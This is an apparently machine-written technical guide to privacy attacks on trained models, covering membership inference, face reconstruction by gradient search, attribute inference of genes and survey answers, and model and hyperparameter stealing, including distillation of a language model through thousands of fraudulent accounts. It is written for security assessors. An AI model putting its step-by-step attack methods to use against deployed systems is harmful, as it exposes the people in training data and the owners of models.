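# Model inversion and model stealing: testing what a model's answers reveal about its training data and its design

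## What a deployed model can reveal, and to whom

Model inversion and model stealing are attacks on trained machine-learning models. In model inversion, an outsider uses a model's outputs or internal numbers to infer something hidden about the data behind it, such as a face, a diagnosis or someone's answer in a survey. In model stealing, the outsider tries to recover the model's internal numbers, behaviour or training settings without the owner's permission. Either attack can be carried out through the interface that paying customers use, without breaking in. A related attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It is the easiest of the three to mistake for another, but a model that does well on a membership inference test may still be vulnerable to inversion or stealing.

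### A classifier and its training

Suppose a company with 40 employees wants a camera at its entrance to recognise them. It collects ten black-and-white photographs of each person, trains a model on seven and keeps three for testing, which gives 280 training photographs and 120 test photographs. Each photograph is a list of 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. These sizes come from the face database that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* to reconstruct faces.

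The company builds a classifier, a function that takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list, here one of 40 names. To pick a name, it computes a probability for each one, called a confidence value. For a photograph of an employee called Anna, the confidence values might be 0.91 for Anna, 0.05 for Boris and a total of 0.04 for the other 38 people, so the classifier returns "Anna".

Softmax regression, about the simplest model that does this job, has a separate weight for each pixel and each name. For name $k$ it adds up the weighted pixels, $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, and then turns the 40 totals into probabilities that sum to 1:

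$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$ are the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. There are 40 × 10,304 + 40 = 412,200 of them.

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training photographs. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct name. A confidence of 0.91 in Anna gives a loss of −ln 0.91, or about 0.09, while 0.30 would give 1.20. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes and repeats. Where the loss is at a minimum, all the slopes are zero because no small change to the parameters can lower it.

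With so many parameters and only 280 photographs, the model can also fit accidental details, such as a lamp that stood behind Boris. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as loss + λ × penalty, where λ is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, a loss of $(w-3)^2$ and a penalty of $w^2$. Without the penalty, training ends at $w = 3$. With λ = 0.5, the slope of the total is $2(w-3) + w$, which is zero at $w = 2$, so the penalty has pulled the weight a third of the way back to zero. Finding a good λ is expensive because it means training many times with different values, so a company may want to keep it secret.

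### Black-box and white-box access

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the parameters and can compute gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters while the photographs stay fixed. A white-box attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute how the classifier's confidence value for "Anna" changes with each pixel. The attacker can then use these gradients to alter a blank image so that the value rises.

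An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute all 10,304 slopes in one calculation. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate them. The crude way is to brighten one pixel at a time and compare each result with the result for the unaltered image, which takes 10,305 queries for a single step. At Google's minimum price for its prediction service around 2016, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each step would have cost about five dollars. Keeping the parameters private therefore makes this attack slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey of model inversion by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), lists other ways to estimate gradients or search without them.

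Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals. An interface may return only the name, the name with its confidence value, or all 40 values to many decimal places. Its documentation may also help an attacker. Fredrikson and colleagues assumed that their attacker could read a model's error statistics and the frequency of each feature value in the training data, because the services of the time mostly published them.

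Definitions of "white-box" vary. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses the term for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It calls anything between that and a black box "gray-box", such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. For model inversion, the narrower meaning, which excludes knowledge of the training data, is more useful because an attacker who already had the training photographs would not need to reconstruct the faces in them.

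### Three attackers at the door

Now let three strangers query the staff classifier.

One attacker has a photograph of Anna and wants to know whether the company trained its model on it. In this attack, called membership inference, the attacker already has the whole record and learns only whether it was in the training data. For a door camera, that may be harmless, unless the company had promised to use only badge photographs. In medicine, it can be serious. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives the example of a model built from the records of people with one disease, where knowing that a patient's record was in the data can amount to knowing the diagnosis. The attack works because models often behave differently on records from their training data, commonly (though not only) because of overfitting.

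Another stranger has only Anna's name and wants to use the model to find out what she looks like. This is model inversion, and sources disagree about what the attack recovers. Fang and colleagues write that it lets an attacker fully reconstruct training samples. NIST writes more cautiously that the attack produces a representative of a class, similar in content to the training images, but cannot directly recover the images themselves. NIST's description fits the early attacks better. Even that limited result is a privacy problem for the staff classifier, because each class is one person and a representative of the class "Anna" is a likeness of Anna. If the classes were "smoker" and "non-smoker", the same procedure might produce a face that belongs to nobody.

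In attribute inference, another form of model inversion, the attacker knows most facts about a person and guesses a missing one. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* points out that if a model has learned a true correlation, say between visible traits and a genetic risk, anyone can apply it to people who never contributed data. No choice of training records would prevent this, and people may disagree about whether it is a privacy breach or ordinary science. An assessor should test the attack separately on people inside and outside the training data, because only the difference between the two groups measures what a person risks by contributing.

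An outsider may also want to copy the classifier itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call this "model extraction" and list several motives. A customer may want to stop paying for queries. A spammer, or anyone else the model is meant to catch, may want a private copy to practise against. An attacker who ultimately wants the training data may steal the model first, because they would have white-box access to a good copy and could run inversion attacks on it that were impractical on the original. NIST also describes model stealing as often a step toward other attacks.

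| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gains | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record and query access | Whether that record was in the training data | The person in the record |
| Model inversion of a whole input | A label, such as a name, and black-box or white-box access | A likeness of the person behind the label | That person |
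| Model inversion as attribute inference | Most facts about a person, and the outcome that the model predicts | The missing fact | That person, even if absent from the training data |
| Model stealing: parameters or behaviour | Query access and money for queries | A copy | The model's owner, then the people in the data if the thief inverts the copy |
| Model stealing: hyperparameters | The training data, the training algorithm, and the parameters or a way to steal them | Settings such as λ | Whoever paid to find the settings |

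An attacker who already has the training data may still want to steal a model's hyperparameters. Wang and Gong consider a customer who uploads their own data to a training service, where the method of choosing the hyperparameter λ belongs to the service.

NIST classifies all of these as privacy attacks, but separates attacks on data privacy from attacks on model privacy. The distinction matters in practice because differential privacy limits membership inference by definition but gives no guarantee against model stealing. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training record barely changes what training produces.

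### From prediction services to language models

These attacks developed alongside machine learning as a service, which Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, offered by 2015. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model, and the model answered queries over the web. Tramèr and colleagues compared those four services with PredictionIO, an open-source framework. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept their models black-box, while BigML and PredictionIO let users download them. Google and BigML allowed a model's owner to charge others for queries, and BigML's price ranged from 10 cents to 5 dollars per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription. All except PredictionIO returned confidence values along with the label.

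Services returned confidence scores to help customers judge predictions, but the scores also gave attackers detailed information about the model. Fredrikson and colleagues used them to reconstruct faces, and Tramèr and colleagues used them to solve for a model's parameters.

A language model service sells queries in much the same way. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the service picks one. One can think of the model as a classifier run repeatedly, with tokens as labels. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, shows what a customer could see in October 2026. The service returns text and, on request, the log probabilities of each token in the answer and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A log probability of −0.105 corresponds to a confidence of 0.90, so these are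 the same kind of confidence values a classifier returns, written as logarithms and limited to the top 20 tokens. Support for these options varies by model, even within one company, so an assessor has to check the particular model.

However, copying a model no longer requires those numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it is stealing when done without permission. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), three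 US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation to six companies. Both accusations come from the injured party or its government, and Anthropic describes its evidence, such as matching network addresses and account metadata, without reproducing it. The method itself is not in doubt, though, and because it needs only the text of a model's answers, hiding every probability does not prevent it.

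### The order of an assessment

For anyone who has to judge how exposed a model is, the work goes in roughly this order.

1. List what the interface returns. For the staff classifier: the name only, or confidence values too, for how many names and to how many decimals? Include what the documentation gives away and what the interface accepts. Tramèr and colleagues found services that answered queries with some features left blank, and this made some of their attacks much more effective.

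2. Name the secret to be protected. It could be Anna's face, the presence of one photograph in the training set, the 412,200 parameters or the value of λ. Each calls for its own attack.

3. Set a baseline guess, meaning the score of someone who never touches the model. Fredrikson and colleagues compared their attribute inference with a coin flip and also with an attacker who always gives the commonest answer. The second comparison is usually the harder one to beat. If 10 of the 40 employees wear glasses, answering "no glasses" every time is right in 75% of cases, and an attack that reaches 78% has got very little out of the classifier. For model stealing, a sensible baseline is the best classifier the attacker could train without sending a single query.

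4. Run the attack with the access a real outsider would have, and count the queries. Then run it white-box, to see how bad the worst case is.

5. Score it against the baseline. Say a membership inference attack picks out 200 of the company's 400 photographs as training photographs and is right about 170. Its precision, the share of its picks that are correct, is 85%, and its recall, the share of the 280 training photographs it found, is 61%. The 85% sounds impressive until one notices that picking all 400 would give a precision of 70%. Model inversion needs an evaluator, a separate classifier or judge that decides whether each reconstruction shows the intended person. For model stealing the score is fidelity, how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the staff classifier mislabels 9 of the 120 held-back photographs, a copy with perfect fidelity on them makes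 the same nine mistakes.

6. Add a defence, such as returning 0.9 in place of 0.91 or dropping confidence values altogether, and measure what honest users lose by it.

7. Attack again, with an attack adjusted to the defence. Published work often stops short of this. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding confidence values sharply weakened their attacks, and stated plainly that they had not yet tried adapting the attacks to it. NIST recounts how, in the neighbouring study of inputs built to fool classifiers, defences tested only against weak attackers kept falling to stronger ones.

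## Testing whether a model reveals a person's hidden attribute

Attribute inference is the easiest form of model inversion to run, because the missing fact usually has only a few possible values and an attacker can try them all. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested it on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can allow a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A consortium therefore pooled patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and trained a model to predict the dose from facts such as age, height, weight, race, other medicines and versions of the two genes. Hospitals usually keep such records private, but researchers publish the models.

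### Trying each version of a gene

The attacker knows a patient's settled dose and some background facts, and wants to know which version of VKORC1 the patient carries. There are three: G/G, A/G and A/A. The attacker fills in each one, runs the model and computes a score:

$$\text{score}(g) = \Pr(g) \times \text{fit}(\text{known dose},\ \text{dose predicted with } g)$$

Pr(g) is the prior, the share of patients who carry version g. Medical studies commonly report this share. The fit is calculated from the model's published error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a prediction that misses the known dose by $d$ has a fit of $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for a perfect match.

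Take an invented patient whose dose is 28 mg a week, and let σ be 10 mg.

| Version | Prior | Predicted dose | Fit | Prior × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.35 | 44 mg | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| A/G | 0.36 | 34 mg | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| A/A | 0.29 | 24 mg | 0.92 | 0.27 |

A/A fits the dose slightly better, but A/G is more common, so the attacker guesses A/G. Dividing A/G's score by the total of 0.67 gives a probability of 45%.

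If the attacker doesn't know the patient's weight or other medicines either, the method runs the model on every combination of the missing facts and adds up the scores for each gene version. This requires a probability for each combination, but the attacker knows only how common each fact is on its own, so the method multiplies those frequencies as if the facts were independent. Some facts, such as height and weight, are not independent, which can make the guesses less accurate.

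The attack worked for only one of the two genes. For the 2,644 patients in the training data, always guessing the most common version of VKORC1 was right 36% of the time, and the attack was right about 58% of the time. A model trained on the records specifically to predict the gene was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common version was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better. An assessor therefore has to test each sensitive attribute separately.

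Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on 853 patients whose records had not gone into the model. The attack on VKORC1 was 3 points more accurate for training patients than for these 853, and a gap remained when they split the data in other ways. (They give the gap as 4 points in their introduction, but in their results that figure is for a different measure.) So the attack would have achieved roughly 19 of its 22-point gain over guessing even against a patient who never contributed a record.

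They then trained the dosing model with differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε at 1 or below, the gap between training patients and outsiders disappeared, and at ε = 1 the attack on VKORC1 beat guessing by only 5 points. But the noise added for privacy made the doses worse. In simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1.26, compared with giving everyone the same starting dose. The gap returned at ε = 5 and above, so no setting they tried both kept patients' genes private and gave useful doses.

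### Counting people on the paths of a tree

A year later, in the paper that also reconstructed faces, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees that customers had published on BigML. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether a person smokes and then whether they are over 45, and each route from the first question to a prediction is called a path. Their black-box attack used the warfarin method, but because a tree predicts a label instead of a dose, they measured fit using a published table of how often the tree confused one label with another.

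Trees downloaded from BigML came with the number of training records on each path, and the white-box attack uses these counts. For each possible answer $v$ to the sensitive question, the paper's formula amounts to

$$\Pr(v) \times \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\phi_i(v)}{\sum_j p_j\,\phi_j(v)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of training records on path $i$, and $\phi_i(v)$ is 1 if someone who answered $v$ could follow that path and 0 otherwise. As printed, the two sums are identical and cancel. That leaves only the prior, so the attacker would always give the commonest answer. The formula makes sense if the upper sum covers only the paths that also fit the known facts, while the lower sum covers every path that fits $v$. This is a reading, not something the paper spells out, but the attack in the experiments did not always give the commonest answer, so the program behind them cannot have followed the printed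 version.

On this reading, the fraction estimates how common the known facts are among people who answered $v$. Suppose a tree's training data came from 100 people, of whom 20 answered yes to a question about infidelity and 80 answered no. The attacker knows a man's age, region and smoking habits, which match 8 of the people who answered yes and 4 of those who answered no. The score for yes is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the score for no is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the probability of yes is 2/3. Anyone with the survey data would get the same answer by counting, since 8 of the 12 people who match the facts answered yes. If the tree never split on infidelity, every path would fit both answers, so the fraction would be the same for each and the attacker would have only the prior of 20%.

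Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attacks on two surveys. The first, by the news site FiveThirtyEight, asked Americans how they like their steak and what risks they take, including whether they had ever cheated on a partner. Only 332 rows were complete enough to use. The second was part of the General Social Survey, with 16,127 usable rows, and the sensitive question was whether the person had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

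| Survey | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak survey | White-box | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% |
| Steak survey | Black-box | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Steak survey | Always "no" | 82.9% | none named | 0% |
| General Social Survey | White-box | 80.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| General Social Survey | Black-box | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| General Social Survey | Always "no" | 82.0% | none named | 0% |

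About 57 of the 332 respondents to the steak survey had admitted infidelity. The white-box attack flagged 12 of them and nobody else, while the black-box attack flagged 14 people, 12 of them correctly. In the General Social Survey, about 3,200 people had answered yes, and the white-box attack flagged roughly 22.

One of the accuracy figures for the General Social Survey must be wrong. An attack that never wrongly predicts "yes" is at least as accurate as always predicting "no", because each "yes" corrects an error. The other results imply that "no" was right just over 80% of the time, not 82.0%. The white-box attack was therefore about a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than always predicting "no".

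Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) argue in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* that accuracy is a poor measure here, and they recommend two measures that give zero to an attacker who always says "no". The G-mean is the square root of recall times the share of true "no" answers that the attack gets right. For the white-box attack on the steak survey it is √(0.211 × 1), or 0.46. A coin flip scores 0.50, so an attack that exposed 12 people without wrongly accusing anyone scored worse than chance on this measure. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It is about 0.43 for the steak survey and 0.07 for the General Social Survey, which is closer to common sense. An attacker still needs precision to judge how far to trust an accusation. Mehnaz and colleagues also found that some groups, such as those defined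 by gender or race, were more exposed than others, so an average over everyone can understate the risk to the most exposed.

### People inside and outside the training data

The table covers only people whose answers were used to train the trees. To see how much that mattered, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and compared the attacks on people inside and outside the training half. They report in their summary that white-box precision on the steak survey was 593 times better for people inside, and recall 371 times better. That is hard to believe, because it would put precision for people outside below 0.2%, when picking names at random would be right about 17% of the time. They may have written multiples where they meant percentages. Their discussion of the paper's chart gives more plausible gaps of up to 70% in precision and 20% in recall.

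Even so, the gap is far larger than the 3 points in the warfarin study. The likely reason is that the warfarin model was one linear formula fitted to thousands of patients, so no single patient could affect it much. A tree grown from 166 people can have paths that only one of them followed. If such a path includes the sensitive question, its count of 1 reveals that person's answer. An outsider with the same age, region and habits would land on the same path, and the attacker would attribute the first person's answer to the outsider.

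Fredrikson and colleagues also tested a defence that controlled where in the tree the sensitive question could appear. They changed the training program so that it considered this question at only one set position in the order of questions. For each position from first to twelfth, they trained trees on 100 random samples of the steak survey and ran the white-box attack. The attack worked best when the question came in the middle. The trees used the question most often when it was eighth, and about a sixth as often when it was twelfth, by which point many branches had already ended. When the question came first, the trees were most accurate at their proper task, and the attack was only 1% more accurate than always answering "no".

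The test is weak evidence that this defence works without drawbacks. The undefended attack had beaten always guessing "no" by only 3.5 percentage points, but that gain represented 12 people exposed with certainty, so even one point is about three people. The experiment used a single small survey and reported accuracy, not precision or recall, and the attack was not adapted to the new trees. An assessor who wants to rely on this defence should count the people the attack correctly identifies and check tree paths with only one or two records.

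### Whether the attack is only statistics

Some privacy researchers think that most inference of hidden attributes is not an attack. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, made this objection in a 2016 blog post, which *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Bun, Desfontaines and eight colleagues (2021) made a later version of it in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They imagine a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can infer that his risk is raised. They argue that the studies cannot have violated his privacy, since the studies predate his birth, and that claiming otherwise is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

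Bun and colleagues were defending the US Census Bureau, which had applied differential privacy to its 2020 figures. Critics had used the protected figures to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters from their names and addresses. Because the predictions were as accurate as those from the older data, the critics concluded that the protection had failed. Bun and colleagues replied that the figures were supposed to preserve the patterns behind such predictions. They argued that a prediction describes a link between names, places and ethnicity rather than the voter, since a voter who moves across the country gets a different prediction.

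This objection explains most of the warfarin result, since the attack did nearly as well on patients who had contributed no training data. It doesn't explain the remaining 3 points, and it explains much less of the steak survey result. If an attack is far more precise about the people whose answers trained the tree than about everyone else, it is using information from those people's answers and not just a general link between steak and infidelity.

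*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested the objection more rigorously by comparing several published black-box attacks with imputation on census and hospital records. Imputation fills in missing values using patterns in other records, and it requires no access to the target model. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common answer beat three of the attacks, including a version of the one that Mehnaz and colleagues had proposed. The only attack that consistently beat the most common answer multiplied the model's confidence value by an imputed probability, and it was about as accurate as imputation alone.

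They then changed the test in two ways. The attacker now picked the 100 people it judged most likely to have the sensitive value, instead of guessing for everyone. They also varied how much data the attacker had, from 5,000 records similar to the training data down to 50. The target model was a neural network trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone. The attacker wanted to find Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the records. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

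| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The white-box attack uses the numbers that individual units inside the network compute from the input. The attacker takes records with known ethnicity, relabels the non-Hispanic ones as Hispanic, and runs them all through the network. Some units still give higher numbers for patients who really are Hispanic. The attacker finds the ten units that best separate the two groups, then enters "Hispanic" for each target patient and computes a weighted average of those units' numbers.

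Attackers with 5,000 records of their own gained almost nothing from the model. According to the paper's caption, imputation beat both attacks, but the white-box figure is slightly higher, a difference well within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, while the white-box attack was right half the time. The network had therefore given the attacker useful information, but according to Jayaraman and Evans it was about Texas hospital patients in general, because the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data. They found that neither differential privacy nor removing the most exposed records reduced that risk.

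The network was overfitted, with 61% accuracy on its training records and 46% on new ones. Overfitting is a common reason for membership inference to succeed, but the attribute attack did no better on training records than on new ones. The two tests can give different results, even though Yeom and colleagues formally connect them in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017).

Jayaraman and Evans thus agree with the objectors about where most of the information comes from, but they don't agree that it is harmless. Bun and colleagues' example works because everyone already knows that smoking causes cancer. Graham Cormode had pointed out in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) that a release can reveal patterns that outsiders did not know and can then apply to individuals. If a hospital network's model discloses such a pattern, it exposes the network's patients even if it has memorised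 none of their records. It also exposes people who were never patients there and had no chance to refuse.

### Separating the sources of a correct guess

Recent studies build this distinction into their tests. Many of them concern synthetic data, artificial records that an organisation generates to resemble real ones and releases in their place. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) uses a test designed to exclude anything an attacker could work out from the population alone, and its attack still recovered individuals' secret attributes. The objection fails in such cases because these people would have been safe if their records had been left out of the data.

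*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) hides each attribute in turn and guesses it from the five most similar records. It does this once with the synthetic data and once with separate real data that the attacker would not have, and counts only the difference as leakage. The method has to be the same both times. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on synthetic tables, observes that every better method of imputation is also a better attack, and it tests recent tools such as TabPFN, a pre-trained network that can fill in a table without further training. If the attack used TabPFN and the baseline used something cruder, part of the difference would come from the software rather than from leakage. The difference also depends on the amount of baseline data. In Jayaraman and Evans's results, the white-box attack beats imputation by 2 points when both have 5,000 records to work from, and by 26 points when both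 have 50.

Comparing people inside and outside the training data can mislead, because the attribute may be easier to guess in one group than in the other. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) avoids this problem by attacking the same records on two models, the target model and a reference model with the same design and settings but different training data. If the attack does consistently better on the target model, that model has probably memorised something about those records.

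An assessor should also check what a study means by attribute inference. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), the attacker uses the numbers a network computes internally from a complete input, such as a profile picture, to guess a trait the network was not meant to predict, such as ethnicity. The attacker's success on that test doesn't show that the network reveals anything about its training data.

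An assessor can combine these comparisons. Suppose 20% of people answered yes to a sensitive question, and the assessor counts how many of an attacker's 100 most confident picks are correct. Picking at random gets 20 right, imputation from data the attacker could realistically obtain gets 45, an attack on a reference model trained on other people gets 55, and the attack on the target model gets 70. The gain from 20 to 45 needs no model, so Bun and colleagues' objection fully applies to it. The gain from 45 to 55 comes from what such a model reveals about the population, and whether it counts as harm depends on whether the pattern was already public. Only the last 15 correct picks depend on these people's own records being in the training data. People could have avoided this last gain by keeping their records out, and it is the only one that differential privacy guarantees to limit.

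## Reconstructing a face from confidence values

An attacker who wants to know one gene can try all three versions, but there are far too many possible faces to try each one. Even if each of the 10,304 pixels could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have 3,102 digits. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues introduced MI-Face, an algorithm that instead starts from a single image and improves it step by step. MI-Face is now mostly of historical interest, but it is simple enough to work through by hand, and later attacks still search for an input that the target model confidently assigns to the chosen person.

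### The algorithm line by line

An attacker who wants to see what Anna looks like does the following.

1. Start from a blank image, with every pixel at 0 (black).
2. Define the cost of an image as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in "Anna". The attacker can add a term for anything already known about the picture. Fredrikson and colleagues set this term to zero here, and used it in a separate attack that tries to sharpen a blurred photograph.
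3. Compute the gradient of the cost, which gives one slope per pixel, and move each pixel downhill by 0.1 times its slope.
4. Clean the image, for example by filtering out noise. This step is optional.
5. Repeat from step 3. Stop when the cost has not improved for 100 steps, when it passes a threshold, or after 5,000 steps.
6. Return the image with the lowest cost.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x_{\text{new}} = \text{clean}\big(x - 0.1\,\nabla c(x)\big), \qquad c(x) = 1 - p_{\text{Anna}}(x)$$

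The paper's pseudocode and text give contradictory rules for stopping the search, both using a threshold of 0.99. In the pseudocode, the search stops when the cost is 0.99 or lower, meaning as soon as the confidence in Anna reaches 1%. With 40 names, a blank image would typically start at about 2.5%, so the search would end after one step. In the text, the search stops when the cost is 0.99 or higher, which would end only searches that were failing. Neither rule fits the reported runs, which took an average of 5.6 steps on the simplest model and thousands on the others. Fredrikson and colleagues probably meant to stop at a confidence of 0.99, which is a cost of 0.01. A test that followed the pseudocode would return nearly blank images and make a vulnerable model look safe.

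### An example with two pixels

Take a classifier with two names, Anna and Boris, and images of two pixels. With only two names, the softmax formula depends only on the difference between their weights. Let Anna's weights minus Boris's be 4 for the left pixel and −4 for the right one, with no constants. The confidence in Anna is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4x_1 - 4x_2)}}$$

For the blank image (0, 0), the confidence p is 0.50. The slope of the confidence for each pixel is p(1 − p) times the pixel's weight, which gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. A step of 0.1 changes the image to (0.1, −0.1). No pixel can be darker than black, so the right one is reset to 0. The image becomes (0.1, 0), and the confidence rises to 0.60. The paper defines pixels as lying between 0 and 1, but its pseudocode doesn't enforce this range, so this example adds a step that does.

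| Step | Left pixel | Right pixel | Confidence in Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 38 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 |

The steps get shorter because p(1 − p) shrinks as the confidence approaches 1. At (1, 0), neither pixel can move further in the direction that raises the confidence. The confidence there is 0.98, short of the 0.99 threshold, so the search ends after another 100 steps without progress.

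The algorithm's update to the pixels was proportional to the weights at every step, and only its size changed. Inverting a linear model therefore returns the pattern of its weights, trimmed to the range of allowed pixel values. *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words* (2015) derives the same result for linear classifiers in general. Among all inputs of a fixed length, the highest-scoring one is the list of weights scaled to that length. For weights of (4, −4) and a length of 1, that is (0.71, −0.71). Trimming loses information, because the right pixel, which counts strongly against Anna when it is bright, ends up black, just as it would if it had no weight.

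With 40 names, the gradient compares Anna with everyone else:

$$\nabla p_{\text{Anna}} = p_{\text{Anna}}\Big(w_{\text{Anna}} - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big)$$

If all 40 confidence values start equal, the first step changes the image in the direction of Anna's weights minus the average of everybody's weights, so a pixel with the same weight for everyone doesn't change.

A list of weights can look like a face because training builds it from photographs. *A Quality Aware Sample-to-Sample Comparison for Face Recognition* (2023) gives the gradients for the softmax layer of a face-recognition network, and the same formulas apply when the inputs are pixels. A training step adds each of Anna's photographs to her weights in proportion to how far the model's confidence in "Anna" falls short of 1, and subtracts everyone else's photographs in proportion to its confidence that they show her.

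Suppose all the weights start at zero, so every photograph gets a confidence of 1/40 in every name. The first training step changes Anna's weights by adding her 7 photographs, each multiplied by 39/40, and subtracting the other 273, each multiplied by 1/40. Each set of multipliers adds up to 6.825, so the change is proportional to the average photograph of Anna minus the average photograph of everybody else. Later steps change the proportions, but the weights remain a mixture of training photographs. MI-Face recovers that mixture, so critics object that it shows a class average and not any one photograph.

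The photographs suited the attack. *The Database of Faces* (AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, 2002) describes pictures taken at the laboratory between 1992 and 1994. Lighting, expressions and glasses varied, but everyone sat upright and faced the camera in front of a plain dark background. Anna's eyes would therefore fall on roughly the same pixels in all seven training photographs, and a mixture of them would still look like a face. A mixture of photographs taken from many angles would have been blurred.

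Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already used almost the same search to see what a network trained on 1.2 million photographs had learned about 1,000 categories. They raised the total for a category, $z_k$, instead of its confidence value, because the confidence can also rise when the totals for other categories fall. Raising the confidence produced less clear images. They also started from the average training photograph, so pixels could become darker as well as brighter.

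### Three networks and a line-up

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked three models trained on the 280 photographs. One was softmax regression. The other two had hidden layers, which are sets of units between the pixels and the names. Each unit adds up its inputs, using its own weights, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The multilayer perceptron had one such layer. The stacked denoising autoencoder had two, each trained to compress its input into fewer numbers from which it could rebuild the original.

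| Model | Units in hidden layers | Error rate | Average steps per face | Average time per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,000 | 4.2% | 3,096 | about 21 minutes |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 1,000 and 300 | 3.3% | 4,728 | about 11 minutes |

The error rates correspond to 9, 5 and 4 mistakes on the 120 held-back photographs. All the attacks in the table were white-box.

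Only the autoencoder attack used the cleaning step. Its search adjusted the 1,000 numbers in the first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After each search step, the program decoded these numbers into an image, filtered out noise, sharpened the result and encoded it again. Each search step was quicker because there were fewer numbers to adjust, but the searches averaged 4,728 steps, so close to the limit of 5,000 that many probably ran out of steps.

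The softmax search could be so short because thousands of pixels act together. Suppose 5,000 pixels each have a weight that is 0.05 higher for Anna than for anyone else. Brightening each of them from 0 to 0.03 raises Anna's total by 7.5 relative to all the others, which takes the confidence from 1/40 to 0.98 while the image stays almost black. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that an attack has produced a recognisable face, so someone has to look at the result.

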